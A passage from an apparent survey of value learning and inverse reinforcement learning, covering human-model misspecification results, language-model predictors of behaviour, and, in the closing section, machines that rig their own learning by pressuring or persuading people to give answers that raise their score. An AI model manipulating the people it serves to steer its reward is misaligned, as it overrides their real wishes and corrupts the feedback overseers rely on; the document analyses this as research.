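Another option is to use what people think about their own preferences. Armstrong has since proposed starting from the comparisons that people make in their heads, such as judging it better to be rich than poor. A machine would collect many of these partial preferences, give each one a weight, and add them up. Some would be meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, which would raise or lower the weights of the others. Suppose a person's wish for cake has a weight of 3 and their wish to eat healthily has a weight of 2. The machine would rank cake above fruit. If the person also wants cravings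 to have less power over them, and this halves the weight of the wish for cake to 1.5, the machine would rank fruit above cake.

The AI alignment researcher Charlie Steiner is sympathetic to this proposal but doubts that people are reliable at the higher level. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), Steiner points out that it would often be disastrous for a machine to act on what people say about how to reason about preferences.

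Steiner's own plan, in *New year, new research agenda post* (2022), gives people's views about themselves a more gradual influence:

1. The machine builds a large number of predictive models of the world, each of which includes a claim about what the person values.
2. It rates the models using some starting rules. These might reward accuracy and simplicity, and favour models that agree with a few examples labelled as good.
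3. It looks in the best models for preferences about how the person wants others to model them.
4. It adjusts the rules slightly to respect those preferences, and repeats the process.

Steiner gives the example of a smoker. A model in which the smoker wants cigarettes predicts their behaviour well, but the smoker wants others to see the smoking as an addiction and not as a true preference. After a few rounds, the rules would favour models that treat it as an addiction. This improves on prediction alone, but it depends on the smoker seeing the habit as an addiction. Bob may be in denial about his health, and if he has no wish for others to treat his smoking as a mistake, the process has no basis for doing so. Steiner also lists the choice of starting rules among the plan's many unsolved parts.

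Using what people say raises a more general difficulty, because speech is also behaviour. A complete policy therefore includes every remark a person would make about their own mistakes. An indifferent planner can produce "I shouldn't have eaten that" as easily as the eating. The remark becomes evidence only on the assumption that people usually mean such remarks and are usually right. Most people would readily accept that assumption, which makes it a good candidate to build into the machine. But people don't notice some of their own biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

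### Learning the planner from many tasks

A designer could also assume that a person plans in the same way across many tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a machine could then learn how the person plans instead of relying on a handwritten model. They were worried that a designer might choose the wrong bias. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a machine that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that they enjoy writing at night. It might then delete the draft so that they could write it again.

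Assuming the same planner everywhere isn't enough, because the reversed pair passes that test. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two further assumptions:

- Known rewards: the machine knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
- Near-optimality: the person is close to rational. The machine first trains its planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It then adjusts the planner and the inferred rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

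The planner was a neural network that took in a map and a reward function and produced a policy. Because the network was differentiable, the machine could infer a person's reward function by adjusting it until the network's policy matched what the person did.

The people were simulated too. They moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One planned optimally, and five had a bias:

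- a naive planner who didn't foresee temptation,
- a sophisticated planner who did,
- a myopic planner who looked only a few steps ahead,
- an overconfident planner who underestimated the risk of slipping, and
- an underconfident planner who overestimated it.

Each also had a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann formula, making 12 demonstrators in all. The machine received 8,000 policies from each demonstrator, and in the experiments with known rewards it also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues calculated how much of the maximum reward an optimal agent would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls of the grid had changed. The table shows their results, averaged.

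| Method | Reward earned, demonstrators without noise | Reward earned, noisy demonstrators | Reward earned, all 12 | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67% | 59% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 75% | 85% | 80% | 59% |
| Network that learns the planner, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% | 60% |
| Network that learns both, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% | 86% | 61% |
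| Network that learns both, with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% | 69% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% | 24% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, so data can supply part of the human model once a designer has supplied the rest. The last row complicates this result. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact calculation recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum, compared with 87% for the learned planner. The exact calculation also beat the learned planner for all five biased demonstrators that acted without noise, although its assumption about them was wrong. Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's imprecision reduces performance more than learning the biases improves it.

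For the noisy demonstrators, the learned planner did better, scoring 92% against 48% for the exact calculation. An exact calculation that allowed for the right amount of noise would probably have done better, but this wasn't tested. A wrong model can also score well on this measure, because if the demonstrator ends up on the best square, a machine only needs to identify that square to get nearly all of the reward.

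The fifth row is the clearest experimental illustration of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without a start from optimal planning, the network predicted the moves of every demonstrator better than any other method did, and the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The planner and the rewards only had to fit each other, so the network could represent an attractive square with a low number, or use any other code. The exact calculation was the worst at predicting moves and the best at recovering rewards from demonstrators without noise. (Several moves are often equally good in these grids, which holds down everyone's accuracy.)

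Learning the model from real people would be harder. Shah and colleagues accept that a person may have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the central assumption. Known rewards are easy to provide in a simulation, but with real people somebody has to know what the person wanted in thousands of tasks. Near-optimality is easier to assume, but it is a weaker form of IRL's standard assumption. As a middle ground, Shah and colleagues suggest combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about biases.

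A designer can also assume a limit on how badly people do, without saying how they go wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps only the reward functions under which each of several people loses at most a stated amount. Suppose two people shop for the same household and want the same things. The first buys cake, and the designer assumes this choice is at most 0.2 units worse than the best one. Cake is then at most 0.2 units less valuable than fruit. The second buys fruit, with a limit of 0.1, so cake is at most 0.1 units more valuable. Together, the two purchases put the value of cake minus the value of fruit between −0.2 and 0.1. This range depends heavily on the assumed limits. If the first shopper's limit were 1, the range would run from −1 to 0.1.

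### Better predictions of real people

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, applied a partly learned planner to the behaviour of 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Standard IRL assumes that people look ahead without limit. Their method instead learned how far ahead people looked, which could vary from moment to moment. They set the range of possible distances in advance and assumed that the rewards did not depend on how far ahead people looked.

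| Method | Actions predicted, crossing | Actions predicted, overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| IRL with unlimited foresight | 55% | 63% |
| IRL with learned, varying foresight | 65% | 72% |
| Copying behaviour, with no reward function | 69% | 79% |

Learned foresight clearly improved IRL's predictions but changed the inferred rewards much less. The rewards from the two IRL methods had a correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Two training runs of the same method agreed about as closely, at 0.80 to 0.85 for crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for overtaking. So most of the improvement came from a better planner rather than a different estimate of what people wanted. Plain copying, which does not estimate what people want, predicted best of all.

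Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred planner with people's scores on an anxiety questionnaire, which were not part of the behaviour it was inferred from. People whose foresight varied less tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.30. This is weak evidence, because the correlation fell to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well people played. Such checks are still useful because they can count against a planner that predicts well for the wrong reasons. No comparable check exists for the rewards.

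### Do language models change the answer?

In 2015, Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, and was interested in the problems that would remain. Much of this progress has now happened. Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Centaur, on 10.7 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted those choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task.

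Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested language models on a larger collection of experiments with 208,021 participants. Centaur predicted people's responses to new tasks better than the model it was based on. A machine with a predictor like this is close to having the table in Christiano's problem, at least for the average participant in an experiment.

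Such a model still doesn't separate values from mistakes. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which trained 14 smaller models on the same data, similarly concludes that they explain nothing about how a person arrives at a choice. This matters for value learning because, in the poker example, two opposite motives led to the same call and could be told apart only by how the player reached her decision.

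According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to refine a simple, interpretable model of a single task until it predicted behaviour almost as well as Centaur did. This method could give value learning more realistic planners than anyone has written by hand. But it selects planners by how accurately they predict behaviour, and many combinations of planner and reward function are equally accurate.

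Value learning also concerns particular people, and Binz and colleagues found that language models are weaker at predicting individuals. They gave the models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores. These facts had practically no effect on predictions of that participant's responses (−0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations).

Companies first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to be the kind of helpful assistant most people use. Binz and colleagues found that this second stage made models worse at predicting human behaviour in almost every comparison. The effect was small, but it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It was among the largest in reasoning tasks, probably because the extra training rewards correct answers and people often give incorrect ones.

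That difference suggests a way to build a model of error. A base model could predict what people do, a reasoning model could infer what they should have done, and the gap between the two outputs would be the mistake. This might work for a logic puzzle, which has a correct answer, but inferring the right choice between cake and fruit would first require knowing what the person values.

Language models do, however, contain a great deal of information about human mistakes, because they are trained on psychology textbooks, advice columns and novels in which people describe temptation, regret and self-deception. This text contains many of the normative assumptions that people share, so a designer who trusts it doesn't need to write them down. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the designer has still chosen what to trust. This is the best reason to think that language models change the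 practical problem.

It is less clear that models apply this knowledge when they should. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models misread people's preferences from their behaviour, and copy choices even when those choices don't reflect a relevant preference. It also argues that models copy a bias even when the text calls it a bias, and that research papers about human biases may therefore strengthen those biases in models. These claims concern models' own decisions. A model could copy anchoring in its own choices and still recognise it in another person's when asked.

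Steiner distinguishes three meanings of "generalising well". Given a set of people's answers to moral questions, a model might predict their answers to similar questions, predict their answers in unfamiliar situations, or give better answers than they did. Better prediction helps with the first two, but the third requires information about what was wrong with the original answers. Steiner points out that a model which only imitates what people write about values might not endorse the steps that lead to a cure for cancer, because people wouldn't know to endorse them.

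One reader disagreed, arguing that this is an ordinary machine learning problem. The machine could find every reasonable interpretation of the data, construct cases where they differ, and ask the person about those cases until few interpretations remain. Language models make that much easier, since they can write the cases and understand the replies. Steiner replied that people give contradictory answers about situations far from their experience. The method also assumes that the degenerate pairs have been ruled out as unreasonable before the questions start.

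Researchers have begun to use language models within IRL. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes reward functions as code and improves them until they explain a set of demonstrations. Agents trained on these rewards succeeded in simulated robotics, grid worlds and Android apps. The method assumes the demonstrations are expert, so the language model supplies knowledge about likely goals and not about likely mistakes. But people can read the code, so if it awarded points for resetting passwords, the user could say that this was wrong. No amount of behavioural data would have shown this.

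Language models can also stand in for people in tests of value inference. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 personas, each with instructions on how much to care about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The models then played three games about shared resources. Abels and colleagues used the models' choices to estimate both what each persona valued and how it departed from perfect play, for example by looking only one step ahead or repeating its last move.

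The inferred values broadly matched the instructions, with some differences between models and games. A description fitted to one game also helped to predict choices in the others, which supports the idea of learning from several tasks. But values inferred from 15 standard preference tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games. If the same is true of people, a machine that relied on such tests would often be wrong about how they trade one value against another. Unlike a study of real people, this experiment had a written statement of the intended values to compare with the results, although the comparison is imperfect because a model may not follow its instructions.

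## How much error in the human model value learning can bear

Behaviour alone can't determine the human model, so a designer has to assume part of it, and some of those assumptions will be wrong. Researchers could improve value learning step by step as they learned more about people if small errors in the model led only to small errors in the inferred values. But if a small error could reverse the inferred values, even a very good model would give little assurance. Mathematical results support both possibilities.

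### Errors that leave the inferred values intact

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate define what it means for a human model to survive an error. Suppose a machine knows exactly how often a person takes each action in each situation. It looks for a reward function R₁ that would lead to this behaviour under its assumed model, f. The person really has the reward function R₂ and behaves according to a different model, g. The assumed model is robust to this error if

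f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

The definition also requires that f can account for any behaviour g produces, and that f leads to an equivalent reward function when f is correct.

Two reward functions are weakly equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, which is enough for a machine that can always carry out an optimal policy. They are strongly equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, which a machine needs when no optimal policy is available and it has to choose among the others.

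Suppose fruit is worth 2 to someone, cake 1 and crisps 0, and a machine assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The machine infers the values from how often the person takes each snack, with the value of crisps fixed at 0.

| How the person really chooses | Fruit | Cake | Crisps | Inferred values | Best snack correct? | All policies ranked correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes |
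| Boltzmann, β = 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 4, 2, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Takes cake a little too often | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.8, 1.1, 0 | Yes | No |
| Gives in to cake | 30% | 60% | 10% | 1.1, 1.8, 0 | No | No |

In the second row, the machine has the wrong β and doubles every value, which doesn't change any decision. In the third row, it ranks the snacks correctly but gets the gaps between them wrong. The person considers cake exactly as good as a coin toss between fruit and crisps, since both are worth 1 on average. The machine values the cake at 1.1 and the coin toss at 0.9, so it would choose cake. In the last row, it serves the wrong snack.

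Skalse and Abate proved which errors each standard model survives:

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct | Errors that leave the full ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

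The optimality model fails even when a person never makes a mistake. Suppose someone likes cake and fruit equally but always takes cake out of habit. A machine that expects people to use all their best options will infer that fruit is worse.

The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error. The exact pattern of a person's mistakes doesn't matter for finding the best policy, as long as the person chooses the best action more often than any other in every situation. Kosoy's DIRL requires the same of its advisor. This condition usually holds when the mistakes are random slips, but it often fails when they come from temptation or procrastination. Alice, who put off her paper until the last day, did the wrong thing on most of the days when a machine could have observed her.

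### How a small error can do great damage

This analysis treats reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it counts a slight error in the inferred values the same as a complete reversal. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate instead measure the distance between two reward functions, which is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. In the snack example, the distance between the inferred and true values is 0 for the person with β = 2, 0.07 for the person who takes cake a little too often, and 0.44 for the person who gives in.

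The distance also limits how much a person can lose when a machine follows the wrong reward function. The maximum loss is proportional to the distance multiplied by the gap between the best and worst policies.

With this measure, Skalse and Abate derived an exact condition for the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. An error in the human model shifts the inferred reward function by at most ε only if the person behaves exactly as the assumed model predicts for some reward function within ε of the true one. The person in the third row meets this condition for ε = 0.07, because they choose exactly like a Boltzmann chooser with slightly different tastes.

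Skalse and Abate proved that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, the condition can fail even when a person's behaviour is close to what the model predicts. Suppose fruit is worth 0.01 more than cake to a person. At β = 1, the model predicts that they will take fruit 50.25% of the time. If they actually take it 49.75% of the time, the machine infers that they prefer cake.

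The person loses only 0.01 per snack here, but the loss can be much larger when an almost even split comes from someone who cares a great deal and chooses badly. For example, people picking between two pension plans they don't understand might split almost evenly, although one plan would leave them much better off. Excluding small reward functions doesn't help, because values of 10.01 for fruit and 10 for cake are large but lead to the same split.

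### A wrong discount rate or a wrong picture of the world

The Boltzmann formula also depends on how much the person discounts later rewards and on what their actions lead to. Errors in these can be much worse than an error in β.

Suppose someone can go straight home, which is worth 1, or stop at the gym on the way. They multiply rewards one step later by 0.85, but the machine assumes 0.9. It considers two reward functions:

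| | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for arriving at the gym | 0 | 90 |
| Reward for going home from the gym | 0 | −100 |
| Value of the gym route at the assumed rate, 0.9 | 0 | 90 − 90 = 0 |
| Value of the gym route at the real rate, 0.85 | 0 | 90 − 85 = 5 |

At the assumed rate, the two functions predict the same behaviour, so the machine cannot tell from that behaviour which is true. If A is true, the person usually goes straight home, but anyone who planned for them using B and the correct rate would send them to the gym.

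A smaller error in the discount rate doesn't remove the problem. With rates of 0.9 and 0.899, rewards of 9,000 and −10,000 would have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate proved that the inferred reward function can be at least 0.5 away from the true one in almost any environment, however close the two rates are. They note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so designers are unlikely to know the exact rate.

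The two errors can cancel out. If the machine keeps using 0.9 on the same streets, it also goes straight home under function B. The errors cause damage when someone corrects the rate or uses the reward function elsewhere, and using it elsewhere is the main reason to infer values instead of copying behaviour.

A wrong model of what actions do has a similar effect. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent on a slippery grid that tries to go right lands to the right, above right or below right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 point for each of these outcomes. Another could give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. Nobody could tell the two functions apart by watching the agent on this grid. But on a grid that isn't slippery, where the agent always lands to the right, the same move earns 1 under the first function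 and −1 under the second.

People often misjudge what their actions do. Reddy's Lunar Lander players, for example, seemed to underestimate gravity. Skalse and Abate conclude that accurate inferences about real people may be very difficult to guarantee. They recommend examining inferred reward functions carefully and combining them with other kinds of data.

These are all worst-case results, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Function B describes someone with strange values, who hates leaving the gym even more than they love arriving. A designer could exclude such functions in advance, but would have to be sure of not excluding the true one.

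### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure error in the human model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from real behaviour, which is 0 if the model gives every action the right probability. They describe the reward function by one or more unknown numbers and measure error in the values by the squared distance between the inferred and true numbers.

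Hong and colleagues also begin with a bad case. They proved that for any set of observations of continuous actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, yet whose values the machine gets badly wrong. Suppose a person can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. They prefer low settings, but are oddly attracted to a band near the top that is so narrow that the attraction hardly changes their overall behaviour. If the machine's only observation falls in this band, it infers that the person likes high settings. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks have to coincide with the actions that the machine recorded.

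Their main theorem rules out such quirks. It assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, and that behaviour responds to the reward in a regular way. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as some reward rises, it can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Then, on average over possible sets of observations,

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence of the model.

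The constant c measures how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. Halving the model's divergence halves the bound, so a more accurate model of the human gives a tighter guarantee.

For example, suppose someone values fruit one unit more than cake. A model with β = 1 predicts that they take fruit 73% of the time, but they actually take it 78% of the time. The machine infers a difference of 1.27 units, an error of 0.27. If the designer knows that the difference is at most 3 units, c is about 0.045 and the theorem guarantees an error of no more than 0.53. If the difference could be as much as 10 units, c is about 0.00005 and the bound is about 17, which is almost useless. When the difference is that large, the person nearly always takes the same snack, so their choices barely depend on its exact size.

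Hong and colleagues also proved that the divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount rate or in the person's beliefs about what actions do. But these bounds can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500, and a divergence of 1 is already large. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than these bounds that the error stays small in practice.

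The first experiments used three small grids, each with a goal, a nearer but less valuable stopping point, and lava. The machine had to infer the goal's value. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew more slowly than the model's divergence from the simulated person.

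The next experiments used Lunar Lander, with the landing pad in three places. The machine had to infer the pad's location from how the player flew. The results were similar for simulated players who misjudged the engines and for players who were still learning.

Hong and colleagues then collected flights from 10 people and trained an imitator on those flights. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The machine's model of the human was a mixture of this imitator and a near-optimal player. As the imitator's share rose, the error in the inferred pad location fell, and small errors in the model never led to a large error in the inferred location.

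This is encouraging, but the machine had to infer only one number in each experiment. The test with people also used a single imitator trained on all 10 players, so it gives little evidence of how well a model of one person has to fit that person.

### Why both results can be right

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reward functions | All of them, unless the designer restricts them | Those described by the unknown numbers, with a single best fit |
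| Measure of error | How differently two reward functions rank policies | Distance between the unknown numbers |
| When the guarantee must hold | For every possible true reward function | On average over sets of observations |
| Result | A tiny error in the model can ruin the inference | The error in the reward is in proportion to the error in the model |

The two theorems are consistent because the conditions of the second exclude the cases the first relies on. Functions A and B explain the trip home equally well, so there is no single best fit. When someone chooses almost at random, their behaviour hardly responds to the reward, so c is close to zero and the bound is too loose to be useful.

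Skalse and Abate object to these conditions because in most real problems many reward functions fit equally well, and because Hong and colleagues did not establish how often behaviour is regular enough for their theorem. Hong and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move if an unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate also reject measuring error by the distance between two reward functions' numerical values. Doubling every reward changes these values a lot without changing any decision. Reversing the sign of very small rewards reverses every preference, yet the values hardly change.

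How much a designer knows in advance probably decides which result applies. If the only unknown is where a landing pad is, the designer can infer it from observations even with a rough model of the pilot. If the unknown is everything a person cares about, many more pairs like A and B are possible. Skalse and Abate describe an intermediate case. Suppose the true reward function has a 95% chance of belonging to some set of plausible functions, and the machine chooses only from that set. If the human model is robust within the set, the machine's inference is accurate with at least 95% probability.

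*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly assumes that an expert's behaviour in every environment fits a single reward function close to the true one. This covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal. With enough data, a machine that applies the inferred reward function in a new environment then does about as well as the expert would. This guarantee is useful for minor mistakes, but someone who gives in to temptation in one place and resists it in another might not fit any single reward function close to the true one.

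### Irrational people can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. They simulated several kinds of irrational behaviour, including random choice, short-sightedness, optimism, and overestimating one's control over chance. The machine was given an exact model of how each simulated person made decisions and used Bayes' rule to infer what they wanted.

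In 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states and 64 possible reward functions, irrational people could reveal more about their values than rational people did. This was true at some level of every irrationality tested except a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. With 30 observed actions, moderately optimistic people revealed the most.

A rational person's behavior can reveal little about what they want, because they often act the same way under different preferences. In one grid, a large reward lay beyond a hole and a small reward lay nearby. A rational person took the long way round to the large reward whether the small one was worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person went to the small reward if it was worth 1, so their route showed whether they valued it.

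Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a driving simulation. There were four possible reward functions, so a machine that guessed would give the true one a probability of 25%. The table shows the average probability that the machine gave to the true function, converted from their measure of accuracy.

| How far ahead the driver planned | Probability given to the true reward function | Similarity between inferred and true rewards (1 = same direction) |
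|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 steps | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 steps | 25% | 0.350 |

The averages are geometric means, and the last column comes from a second inference method. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two cars, so the machine learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

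These benefits depend on having the right model. When the machine assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 and the person was irrational in some other way, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. For example, someone who looks only four steps ahead may go to a poor reward because they can't see a better one. Using the Boltzmann model, the machine would infer that the poor reward must be nearly as good as the better one. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between irrationalities.

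A machine can do worse than guessing by assigning high probability to the wrong reward function. On the measure Chan and colleagues used, the penalty is 1.4 points if the machine gives the true reward function a 25% chance, and 4.6 points if it gives it a 1% chance.

An imperfect model of the human can still help. In many cases, a machine given the type of irrationality but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true when the machine modelled short-sightedness as heavy discounting but the person ignored everything beyond a certain number of steps. This supports improving models gradually, though Chan and colleagues accept that a machine needs a precise model to learn more from irrational people than from rational ones.

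They didn't test real people, because nobody knows real people's reward functions. They point out that asking people what they want wouldn't solve this, since the experimenter would need to know which irrationalities affected the answers. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task. That could work for driving, but it would help only if people could imitate the right kind of short-sightedness.

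### When a wrong β matters

In Skalse and Abate's analysis, a wrong β does not harm the ranking of policies, assuming unlimited data and a β that is the same in every situation. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) finds that overestimating β can do serious harm when a machine receives only a few pieces of feedback.

Suppose someone values fruit one unit more than cake but takes cake once by mistake. A machine starts with even odds between this preference and the reverse. If it assumes β = 1, the mistake moves the odds to 2.7 to 1 in favour of the wrong preference. If it assumes β = 5, they move to 148 to 1. Underestimating β is safer. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function still fits as well as any other, and the machine only takes longer to become confident.

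Ghosal and colleagues tested this in simulated grids with 1,000 possible reward functions. The machine first estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback about known goals, then inferred an unknown goal from five more. For very unreliable people, estimating β worked much better than assuming β = 1 and nearly as well as knowing the true β.

Adjusting β also helped with some systematic errors. It reduced regret for short-sighted people and for people who cared only about the most intense moment of an experience, but not for optimists. A machine with the correct model of the bias often did much better than one that only adjusted β.

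The best β also depends on the kind of feedback. In one study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult, while the comparisons were easy. Estimating β separately improved what the machine learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons. It helped most when the machine could choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample was small, and the method requires people to pursue a goal the experimenter gives them, which may not show how reliably they pursue their own.

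Reliability can also vary within one kind of feedback. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that the standard model of human comparisons can give the wrong answer, even with unlimited data, if evaluators pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. Suppose two pairs of answers each differ in quality by one unit. People study the first pair closely and choose the better answer 95% of the time, but skim the second and choose the better answer 55% of the time. A machine that assumes β = 1 throughout infers a difference of 2.9 units for the first pair and 0.2 for the second. It ranks the answers within each pair correctly, but would sacrifice far too much of the kind of quality that differs in the second pair to gain a little of the kind that differs in the first.

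One remedy, proposed in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), is to adjust β for each comparison according to how trustworthy the choice is likely to be, so that choices affected by a known bias count for less. The designer still has to recognise where the bias occurs, and that knowledge is also part of the human model.

### Measuring and reducing the error with real people

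Near-optimal models can differ greatly from real behaviour. *AssistanceZero* compared several models of people building houses in a computer game. Two models that chose actions almost optimally for a known goal predicted people's actions poorly and built faster than people did. A model that copied recorded behaviour predicted actions well but built too slowly. The model that matched people best combined copying with planning. It predicted actions well and built at about the same speed as people. The comparison measured only how well the models matched people's behaviour, so it doesn't show how far the near-optimal models would have misjudged what people wanted to build.

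Designers can also reduce the mismatch by changing how people give feedback, as Knox and colleagues had suspected. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that teaching people about a particular model of preference moved their answers towards it. In another experiment, participants' preferences differed significantly from a control group's, whether the target was the summed-reward model or the regret model (p < 0.001 in each case).

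Changing only the wording of the question had a less predictable effect. The regret model fit people's answers slightly better when the question was designed for a different model than when it was designed for regret. Training seems more reliable than rewording, at least in these tasks. Neither can help when the model is applied to behaviour people have already produced without instructions, such as years of purchases or browsing.

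## When the machine can change the person or what the person sees

The results on misspecification concern a machine that only observes a person. A machine in use also acts, and its actions can change what the person wants, what they say, or how much of its work they see. What it then learns about the person depends partly on its own actions.

### Steering the answer

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argues that if a machine's goal depends on what it learns, the machine has a reason to influence what it learns. For example, a robot might not know whether to deliver a parcel to someone's home or office. Suppose it gets 10 points for a correct delivery and loses 3 for the energy it uses going to the office, and the person is equally likely to want either place. The robot can ask neutrally, pressure the person into answering "home", or make them answer by tossing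 a coin.

| What the robot does | Average score if the answer decides which delivery is correct | Average score if the person already had a wish |
|---|---|---|
| Asks neutrally | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Pressures them to answer "home" | 10 | 5 |
| Makes them toss a coin | 8.5 | 3.5 |

If the designer has defined the robot's goal as whatever the person answers, the robot benefits from pressuring the person. But if the answer is only evidence of a wish the person already had, pressure makes it useless as evidence, which leaves the robot worse off.

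*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process riggable if the machine can push it towards a reward function it prefers. Before the robot asks, its belief in "home" is 50%. A neutral question moves this to 0% or 100%, which still averages 50%, but pressure moves it to 100% every time. The coin toss also keeps the average at 50%, so it doesn't rig the process, even though the answer no longer has anything to do with what the person wants. The paper calls a process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts outside the machine's control, and this stronger property rules out the coin toss too.

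A machine with a riggable process may even choose an action that is worse under every candidate reward function. Suppose a kitchen robot makes ten cups of tea and three of coffee a day, and will score itself by whichever drink its owner names. Left alone, the owner would say "coffee". If the robot spends time persuading the owner to say "tea", it makes only nine cups of tea and two of coffee, but its score rises from three to nine.

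### Which human models endorse giving heroin?

Armstrong also discusses a person who would refuse heroin if asked, but would ask for more after someone forced a dose on them. Whether a machine would give the first dose depends on its model of the human.

In the discussion of Armstrong's essay, Jessica Taylor gave a numerical version of the case. The machine initially assigns a 40% probability to the person liking heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, and people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time. The table applies these numbers to three models.

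| Human model | Belief that the person likes heroin, after a dose and a "yes" | Value of giving the dose, as the machine judges it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| People are right 80% of the time, with or without a dose | 73% | −1 |
| The same, but a separate model correctly predicts the "yes" | 73% | +2.3 |
| After a dose, people say "yes" whatever they like | 40% | −1 |

Under the first model, the machine puts the probability of a "yes" at only 44%. Its belief, averaged over both answers, stays at 40%, so it gains nothing by giving the dose and could learn as much by asking. Under the second model, the machine is certain it will hear "yes" but still plans to treat the answer as evidence, so it gives the dose.

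Taylor and Paul Christiano both objected that nobody proposes the second design. A Bayesian machine uses the same model to predict what people will say and to interpret what they say. If it knows that its action will produce the "yes", it learns nothing from hearing it, and if it doesn't know, it has no reason to act to get that answer. Defenders of CIRL, the game in which a person and a robot share one reward, make the same point. The true reward function exists before the robot acts, and the robot maximises expected reward under its initial beliefs, so it can't gain by rigging what it learns.

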